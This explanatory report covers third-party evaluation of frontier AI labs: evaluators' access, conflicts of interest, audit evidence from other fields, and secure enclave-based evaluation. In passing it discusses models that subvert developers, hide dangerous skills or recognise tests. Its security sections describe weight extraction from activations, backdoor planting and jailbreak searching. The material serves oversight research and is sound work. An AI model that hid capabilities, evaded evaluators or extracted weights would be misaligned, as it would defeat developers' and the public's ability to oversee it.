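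| **Protection from retaliation.** The evaluator has reasonable protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report. | METR has no fee to lose, but could lose access. | OpenAI cannot redact an Apollo Research finding just for being unfavourable. It decides whether Transluce gets more access. |
| **Access.** The evaluator sees what senior staff doing comparable work can see, and can talk to staff candidly and one-to-one. | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. | Different for each pilot. Transluce says its own is not "employee-like". |

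Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the condition on access. OpenAI has brought in more organisations to work inside the company, and Transluce has a clear route to the board. It is too early to judge how well either company protects evaluators from retaliation, because that will become clear only when an evaluator publishes something seriously damaging.

Both companies have trouble meeting the transparency condition. The letter allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could argue that its November redactions qualified because they covered information that might speed up its competitors. But almost anything a company keeps secret might help a competitor, so whether a redaction qualifies depends largely on who decides what is "critical". At present the company decides, and the evaluator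 can only tell readers that the company made that decision.

The letter also mentions AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations that METR used for its Frontier Risk Report. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements without piecing the terms together from announcements and social media posts. The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these to be standardised and enforced. Until someone enforces them, companies can choose which ones to accept.

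### GovAI's seven design questions

Companies that want to admit evaluators have many other choices to make. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommends answers to seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All of these, at a minimum |
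| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they assess the company? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
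| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All of these, agreed in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about unresolved problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

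The recommendation on access is that a developer should give evaluators any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason. By contrast, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI starts with a list of what Transluce may see and gives it the right to ask for more.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment because AI companies change so quickly. Evaluators who stay can also check whether the company fixed a problem. If they come only for a fixed period, the company knows when to behave well. Continuous assessment needs many skilled staff, however, and evaluators who spend years in the same office may grow too friendly with the people they assess. The paper recommends periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap where continuous assessment is not yet feasible.

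The proposals would also require each quarterly report to set out its scope, findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any earlier recommendations the company had not followed. The company could redact sensitive information but not a finding it disliked. It would then have to publish a response saying which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, so any refusal would be public even though the evaluator could not force it to act.

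The last step is to take serious problems to someone who can force the company to act. A senior employee would be formally accountable for dealing with the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can already take disputes over access and redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

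Charnock and colleagues propose taking a concern to the government only if it is particularly serious or unresolved and the company's own governance has failed to deal with it. They expect this reporting route to develop as embedded assessments mature. It would help most in the worst case, where the board itself supports a dangerous decision, but the government would also need the legal power to act. The route might also make companies more reluctant to admit evaluators.

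### Whether the access is too narrow

Critics of OpenAI's pilots mostly accept that the company chose good evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it does not meet the commitment Altman made in September. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Korbak, the dismissed researcher, wrote on X that "employee-like access" had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

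By early December, Apollo Research was complaining as well. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The announcement promised access to selected models, in the plural, but the word "selected" gave OpenAI considerable discretion.

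The disagreement matters because one of the claims Apollo Research set out to test is that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers. Suppose a model goes through three stages of training and Apollo Research can examine only the last. Finding rewarded subversion there would disprove the claim, but if it finds none, the model could still have learned the behaviour in an earlier stage. Narrow access can therefore be enough to find a problem but not to rule one out. Von Arx's colleagues at Nightingale similarly warned that Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definitive result.

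Explaining why OpenAI is starting small, spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

Companies have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. People who work in a company's offices see secrets by accident, and each extra system they can open increases the risk. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that assessments take up staff time, and that companies worry about legal trouble if evaluators find something improper. A pilot with a precise question may also produce a clearer answer than a broad four-month investigation of a large company by six people.

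But most of these reasons apply to Anthropic too, and it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. OpenAI's caution is easier to defend as a first step than as a permanent arrangement. The follow-up with Transluce planned for early 2027 will be a good test of whether that caution is temporary, because OpenAI has said it intends to allow broader and deeper access.

### Access and evidence

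Even very broad access would not guarantee a useful report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a partial answer from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

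METR's work at Anthropic shows another limit: access gave METR evidence, but the terms of publication determined how much of it reached anyone else.

Repeatable tests are the hardest part to arrange. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's alignment tests misses deception in a released model, other researchers may be able to try something similar on the same model. They cannot do that with an internal-only model, or with a conversation that OpenAI declines to confirm. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work in private and report whether it reached the same conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has admitted four but given each a different job.

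## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it examines?

Companies, governments and the public all want evaluators they can trust, but they mean different things by trust. A company wants people who will keep its secrets and understand what they see. The public wants an evaluator that would publish bad news. A government that relies on an evaluator's report needs both, and it also needs politicians with different views to accept the evaluator as fair.

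These demands can conflict. A company comes to trust an evaluator by working with it for years without leaks or unpleasant surprises, but a long and smooth relationship also gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the evaluator has become too lenient. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A government that thinks this movement exaggerates the dangers may expect such an evaluator to be too harsh. Other critics expect the same evaluator to be too lenient because it has friends in the AI companies.

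Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, this rules out almost any evaluator who works inside a developer, since they need its permission, its computers and usually its offices.

### How evaluators depend on developers

Evaluators depend on companies most obviously for access. Torchbearer Community, a group that prepares people to press politicians on AI safety, points out that companies control what evaluators see, when they see it and what the confidentiality agreements allow them to say. Until recently, a company could also have the power to block the whole report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR,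 under terms agreed before Anthropic announced better ones in October. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because the writers know about it while they write.

Evaluators fund their work in different ways, and each has a weakness. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids any fee that depends on the results, as well as other grants or investments from those companies. A fee that doesn't depend on the results removes the most obvious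 incentive to please the customer, but the customer can still hire another evaluator next time.

Accenture has much larger interests at stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be a better way to fund the work, but that neither existed yet. The lack of other funding may excuse the payment, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm with so much other business to protect. The AI Evaluator Forum published its rule against such business the same day.

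Investment from a competitor can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its evaluators in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would probably be biased towards finding too much wrong with OpenAI.

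People also move between evaluators and the companies they examine. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses those who have just left and those who are about to join. Bak-Coleman found examples of both at METR. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, although the correct answer to the checklist's employment question was still "no". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

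None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. A former OpenAI employee may also be unusually good at examining OpenAI, because they know which records exist and where the weak points are likely to be. The job talks are more worrying, since the evaluator still had something to gain from the company.

The shortage of qualified organisations makes all these ties harder to avoid. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Torchbearer Community, names only Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI as the most notable evaluators. UK AISI is part of the UK government. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its website lists fewer than 30 technical staff.

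Good evaluators are scarce, so a company that has promised to admit them cannot easily replace METR. This gives METR some bargaining power, but it would also struggle to replace Anthropic because there are so few frontier developers to study.

### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Gyges denied that METR could be a meaningful check, citing Anthropic's power to expel it and METR's social ties, size and money.

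Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited firm would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.

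METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone control it.

Free tokens are a payment in kind, and Gyges thinks METR's could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points to an indirect financial link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving once supported the organisation from which METR later separated. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut this tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

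The indirect link is the weakest part of the case and matters less than Anthropic's direct control over access. Donors who own part of Anthropic might prefer a gentle evaluator, but they would have to use their influence over METR to get one, and Gyges gives no evidence that any of them did.

The best defence of METR is that it publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. METR published the second review, which raised doubts about the early warning threshold, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have found excuses to leave the criticism out.

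This record is encouraging, but it can't prove that METR is independent of Anthropic. Both times METR still agreed that the risk was low, which made the criticism easier for Anthropic to accept. Readers also can't tell how many criticisms METR considered and dropped, and the redactions in November kept them from judging whether METR had worded its findings too kindly.

METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Much of the criticism therefore applies more to Dario Amodei, who mentioned bank supervisors when he proposed embedding evaluators, than to METR. Gyges is right that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But its reports can be useful to investors, directors and legislators who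 have some power over the company.

Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The review would be cheap compared with the assessments, and readers would learn more from it than from METR's own description of its ties.

### When does it pay to soften a report?

A simple model shows why some of these ties matter more than others. Suppose an evaluator has found something damaging and must decide whether to report it in full. Let R be the value of the future work it hopes to get from the company, and q the chance that an adverse report costs it that work. On average, honesty then costs the evaluator qR. Let d be the chance that somebody detects a softened report, and C the cost to the evaluator if they do. On average, softening costs dC. The evaluator therefore gains from softening when

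qR > dC

Suppose, for illustration, that the future work is worth $2 million and exposure would cost the evaluator $5 million in lost business and reputation. The company chooses its own evaluator, so an adverse report has a 30% chance of ending the relationship. Nobody repeats the evaluation, so the chance of detection is 5%.

| Arrangement | q | d | Cost of honesty (qR) | Cost of softening (dC) | Does softening pay? |
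|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses, and nobody repeats the work | 30% | 5% | $600,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| An independent body assigns the evaluator | 5% | 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 | No |
| The company chooses, and a second team checks one report in five | 30% | 24% | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | No |
| Independent assignment and checks by a second team | 5% | 24% | $100,000 | $1,200,000 | No |

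Independent assignment lowers q because the company can no longer punish an evaluator by choosing another one. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the work without warning, raise d. If a back-check always catches a softened report, as assumed in the table, checking one report in five raises the chance of detection from 5% to 24%. A softened report has an 80% chance of not being back-checked and a 95% chance of not being detected in other ways, so it goes undetected 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76).

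Other business between the evaluator and the company can undo these improvements. If the evaluator also sells the company $100 million of consulting, a 5% chance of losing that contract costs it $5 million on average. Softening its findings would then be profitable even with independent assignment and back-checks, unless exposure cost the evaluator more than about $21 million. Damage to its reputation may well cost a large consulting firm that much, but the example shows why a ban on payment for good findings isn't enough when the parties have other contracts.

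For a nonprofit that takes no fees, R consists of access, free computing and influence. These are harder to measure than fees, but METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies had already influenced what it left out of the Frontier Risk Report. Nobody could have detected the omissions without that disclosure.

The model leaves out conscience. If being dishonest is a loss of H to the evaluator, softening a report benefits them only when qR is greater than dC + H. H may be high among people who joined a nonprofit because AI frightened them, but outsiders can't observe it. The model also assumes that people know when they are softening a report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite psychological work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay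 impartial even if they try. Better incentives might do little to reduce this bias, so it was worth testing whether they change what auditors report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran that test in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

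But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform made four changes:

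1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

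Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. The auditors of those plants had not known this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

The old system produced largely false reports. For particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The most likely explanation is that auditors invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

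Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely passed about 29 of every 100 readings. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) because auditors concealed less of it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

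The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors customers, and a higher fee does little if a plant can add a bribe. Some false reporting also continued under the reform. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

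### Credit ratings, accounts and banks

Evidence from finance also suggests that the amount of business an evaluator has at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

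Job prospects can have a similar effect. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who later went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. This supports the worry about evaluators who discuss jobs with a company while assessing it.

A severe penalty does not always deter auditors. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud came to light. In the model's terms, the penalty C was the loss of the whole firm, but it could do little to deter the people responsible if they thought detection unlikely. In 2002, the United States created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors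 and fines them. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Bank examiners work for the government, so banks cannot dismiss them. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) tests whether examiners make a difference by studying the relocation of a supervisory office. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and several nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its staff left instead of moving, and the number of examinations fell. The affected institutions took more risks than comparable ones, and their failures were more frequent and more costly. The study is good evidence that examination restrains risky behaviour when examiners have legal powers,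 but it offers little evidence about examiners who need permission to enter.

Government examiners can be lenient too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners supervise in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The study attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

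Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied examiners' careers and found that moves from regulators to private employers were more common when enforcement was strict. That would be odd if banks mainly hired examiners to reward leniency. Banks may instead want people who understand the rules.

Together, these studies don't support a general ban on people moving between evaluators and developers. The clear harm in the ratings study came from people judging companies they were about to join.

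### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat's regulator had powers that no AI evaluator has. It could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, and in the year before the experiment about one plant in ten lost its water or electricity as a penalty. Plants had to accept their assigned auditor, and an honest report could hurt them. A frontier developer can withdraw from a voluntary scheme if it dislikes its assigned evaluator, and it need not act on an honest report. Random assignment therefore needs a law, or at least a commitment that companies would find very hard to break.

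AI also lacks settled standards. In the pollution audits, the limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers measured it at the same chimney with the same methods. If the auditors' readings differed widely from the back-checkers' and always favoured the plant, somebody was probably cheating. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable assumptions, so a second team's estimate of 1.4 would not have shown that METR had softened or exaggerated anything.

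Back-checks would therefore catch less in AI than they did in Gujarat. They would work best on questions of fact, such as whether the monitoring records have a gap or whether a model still fails a test when someone reruns it. They would be much less useful for checking an overall judgement that the risk is low.

Independence also depends on the number of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the reformed plants needed. If only three or four organisations can do the work, a company can learn which ones are lenient and lobby for them, and even random assignment gives each a large share of the market.

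The comparison is unfair to AI evaluators in one respect. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling paperwork for less than the measurements would have cost, whereas METR takes no fees and publishes criticism that it could have left out. The experiment shows that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, but it doesn't suggest that AI evaluators falsify 29% of their results.

### Conditions for independence

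Funding should not depend on the findings, and the company should not decide who gets it. A pooled fund could pay evaluators a fixed amount, set high enough to cover careful work, with developers contributing regardless of what the last report found. The same rule should cover free tokens, since a company can withhold those as easily as cash. If a fund is not yet possible, a multi-year contract that the company cannot end because of a finding would lower q while it lasts. The evaluator should also have no other large contracts with the company, because no realistic level of checking makes up for a very large R.

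Several evaluators need access to the same evidence. Four organisations that each examine a different subject bring more expertise, but none can tell whether another has missed or softened something. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's factual checks, chosen after the first team has finished. This would strain the few people qualified to do the work, so it makes sense to start with the findings that matter most to a company's safety case.

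Cooling-off periods should be targeted. An evaluator who begins job talks with a developer should immediately leave any assessment of it, and should wait some time after an assessment before joining the company. People who come from a developer should not judge its work at first, though they could advise colleagues on where to look. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology similarly let experts with ties to relevant companies join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A four-year ban on all such work would be safer in theory, but it could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

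Disclosure is less burdensome, so it can cover many more ties. AEF-1's checklist could cover jobs and consulting in the past four years, current job talks, and investments held by close relatives and major donors. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to soften a report, but it helps readers judge when to look for a second opinion. It also makes softening a report riskier if the tie later turns out to have mattered.

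Protection from retaliation has to cover access as well as lawsuits and fees. An evaluator that criticises a company should keep the same access until the agreed work is finished, and somebody outside the company's management should decide whether there is good reason to end that access early. The protection also has to last beyond the current contract, because evaluators usually fear losing the next assessment most. In a voluntary agreement, a company can promise to renew the contract unless an outside panel finds the work poor, but it could still let the agreement lapse if it no longer wanted evaluators at all.

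## How can deep access be given without leaking secrets?

A developer that fully trusts an evaluator's honesty may still worry about its security. An evaluator with deep access may hold files that competitors and foreign governments want to steal, and a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than a large technology company.

### What developers fear

The worst loss would be the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could keep using the model and train away its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta shared LLaMA with researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They also describe a slower kind of theft called distillation,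 in which the thief asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights because they can be short. An evaluator couldn't memorize weights that fill a hard drive, but could remember a useful training trick without meaning to.

Evaluators also use versions of models with the safeguards removed. A criminal who stole an evaluator's password could get a model that helps with almost anything.

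Finally, a court can order an evaluator to hand over notes it promised to keep secret, for instance when somebody sues the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator and developer agree on procedures for such disclosures. The evaluator might promise to warn the developer in time for it to object, but no contract can overrule the court. A developer has a good case for protecting trade secrets in those notes, but a much weaker one for protecting evidence of its own wrongdoing.

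### What the RUSI taskforce found

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity and elsewhere. They found that decisions about access "remain ad hoc" and security expectations are inconsistent. There is no shared international standard, and companies and governments describe levels of access in different terms. An evaluator may therefore face different security rules at each company, and developers have no agreed way to judge whether an evaluator's computers are secure enough.

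The taskforce rated how much each type of access contributes to each threat. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Ordinary querying is less risky but still lets attackers look for jailbreaks. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make nearly every other threat worse. Cheap remedies include hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically.

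These ratings rest mostly on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported their project financially. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real examples, such as the case of a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, did not involve evaluators. The report is a good checklist of what to guard against, but it doesn't show how often evaluators leak anything. A misconfigured outside test environment did, however, contribute to incidents disclosed in 2026.

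### Company laptops and separate rooms

The simplest way to protect secrets is to have the evaluator work on the company's premises. The evaluator uses a company laptop, in a room away from unrelated projects, with an account that opens only the systems the assessment needs. Software logs what the evaluator does, and someone checks that any files or notes are safe to release before they leave the building. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, supervision and contractual cooling-off periods. They think on-site work can be more secure than remote access, even though evaluators see more, because the company controls the equipment and the room.

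Apollo Research wants similar controls for its proposed assessments of training runs, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Evaluators would need to read raw chains of thought in bulk. Thousands of transcripts could reveal a lot about how a company trains its models, even though a single one may reveal little. Apollo Research would therefore use machines that the developer controls and limit how quickly data can leave them.

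Medical researchers have a similar problem with patient records. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets them test medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. But a hospital usually has no stake in whether somebody else's model passes, while an AI developer both holds the secrets and is being tested.

Security logs that help detect theft also show the company which files the evaluator opened and which questions it asked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that work on secure access has often overlooked evaluators' own privacy, and that without it outsiders can't fully trust their independence or results. A company could let only its security staff read the logs, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to enforce that limit.

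### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a developer and an evaluator each put their secrets into a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and each party checks the signature before sending anything in. This check, called attestation, is most useful if the parties can rebuild the software from public code and confirm that the fingerprints match.

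*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains the idea with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Once they have checked that the enclave is running only this program, they can safely enter their figures.

An AI evaluation is harder because the programs may also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Other software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

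Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't conspire against a user, and that the factory keys won't leak, because the protection fails in either case. The protection also covers only what happens inside the enclave. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, for example, deals with protecting a model while it runs, and warns that an insecure backup of the weights could still expose them.

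### From a request to a released result

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an enclave for white-box work. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding a dangerous skill. Under *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator asks for the signals it needs, such as the model's activations on certain prompts.
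2. Both sides check the enclave by attestation, and the model and the test go in.
3. The test collects its signals through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which does not reveal the weights.
4. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave.
5. The evaluator receives the results that pass through.

The paper describes three ways to set this up, each requiring the parties to trust different people, so that more developers might find one they can accept. According to the paper, the underlying hardware was ready for production, but the interface was still a design that had to be built and tested.

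Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has built a similar prototype. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the prototype ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with an inspection tool from UK AISI. The proposed design would let evaluators record activations, steer the model and compute gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

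Encryption made GLM-5.1 about 7% slower in normal use and 33% slower with the inspection tool attached. The 33% excludes the slowdown from the tool itself, which turns off a shortcut that normally speeds models up. In a separate set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption. Secure inspection therefore took almost five times as long as normal use, mostly because of the tool. That delay is manageable for a few thousand prompts but could be a serious problem for tasks that already take hours.

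### Why the exit needs a limit

An interface that returns activations can leak the weights indirectly. In simplified form, one layer of a model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to produce an output y:

y = Wx

An evaluator who sees a linear layer's inputs and outputs for enough different examples can work out its weights by ordinary regression. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) warns of this risk in a system for analysing genetic data. Someone who sees all the activations between steps can recover the model's weights one piece at a time, which is far easier than recovering them all at once.

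If a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, W contains 100 million weights. Each example provides 10,000 equations, so the evaluator needs 10,000 sufficiently varied examples. A few long prompts could supply them, because the layer processes each word or part of a word separately.

To extract a model's weights, the evaluator needs at least as many output numbers as there are weights, so limiting the volume of data that leaves the enclave works well against this attack. If a model has a trillion weights, each number takes up one byte, and only one gigabyte can leave each day, extracting all the weights would take about 1,000 days. It is safer still to release only summaries, such as how often a probe detected that the model recognised a test.

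Volume limits protect training methods much less, since a valuable idea might fit in one sentence. They can also hinder honest evaluation, because an evaluator who receives only averages may miss the one strange transcript that explains them.

### AVERI's test of a Google model

In summer 2026, AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI could not see Google's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

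After agreeing to work together, the two sides launched the enclave and checked its attestation. Under the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, they could then exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to check that their programs worked together. Each side uploaded its real material and reviewed the other's code, and the test could run only after both had approved. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

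*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares secret test prompts to exam questions, which are useless once the student has seen them. A developer that receives the prompts might train on them by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Governments have another reason to keep prompts private, since questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous information.

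The 2026 pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI because both sides had real secrets to protect. The earlier trial used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that was already a year old and fitted on a single GPU. The largest models would need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

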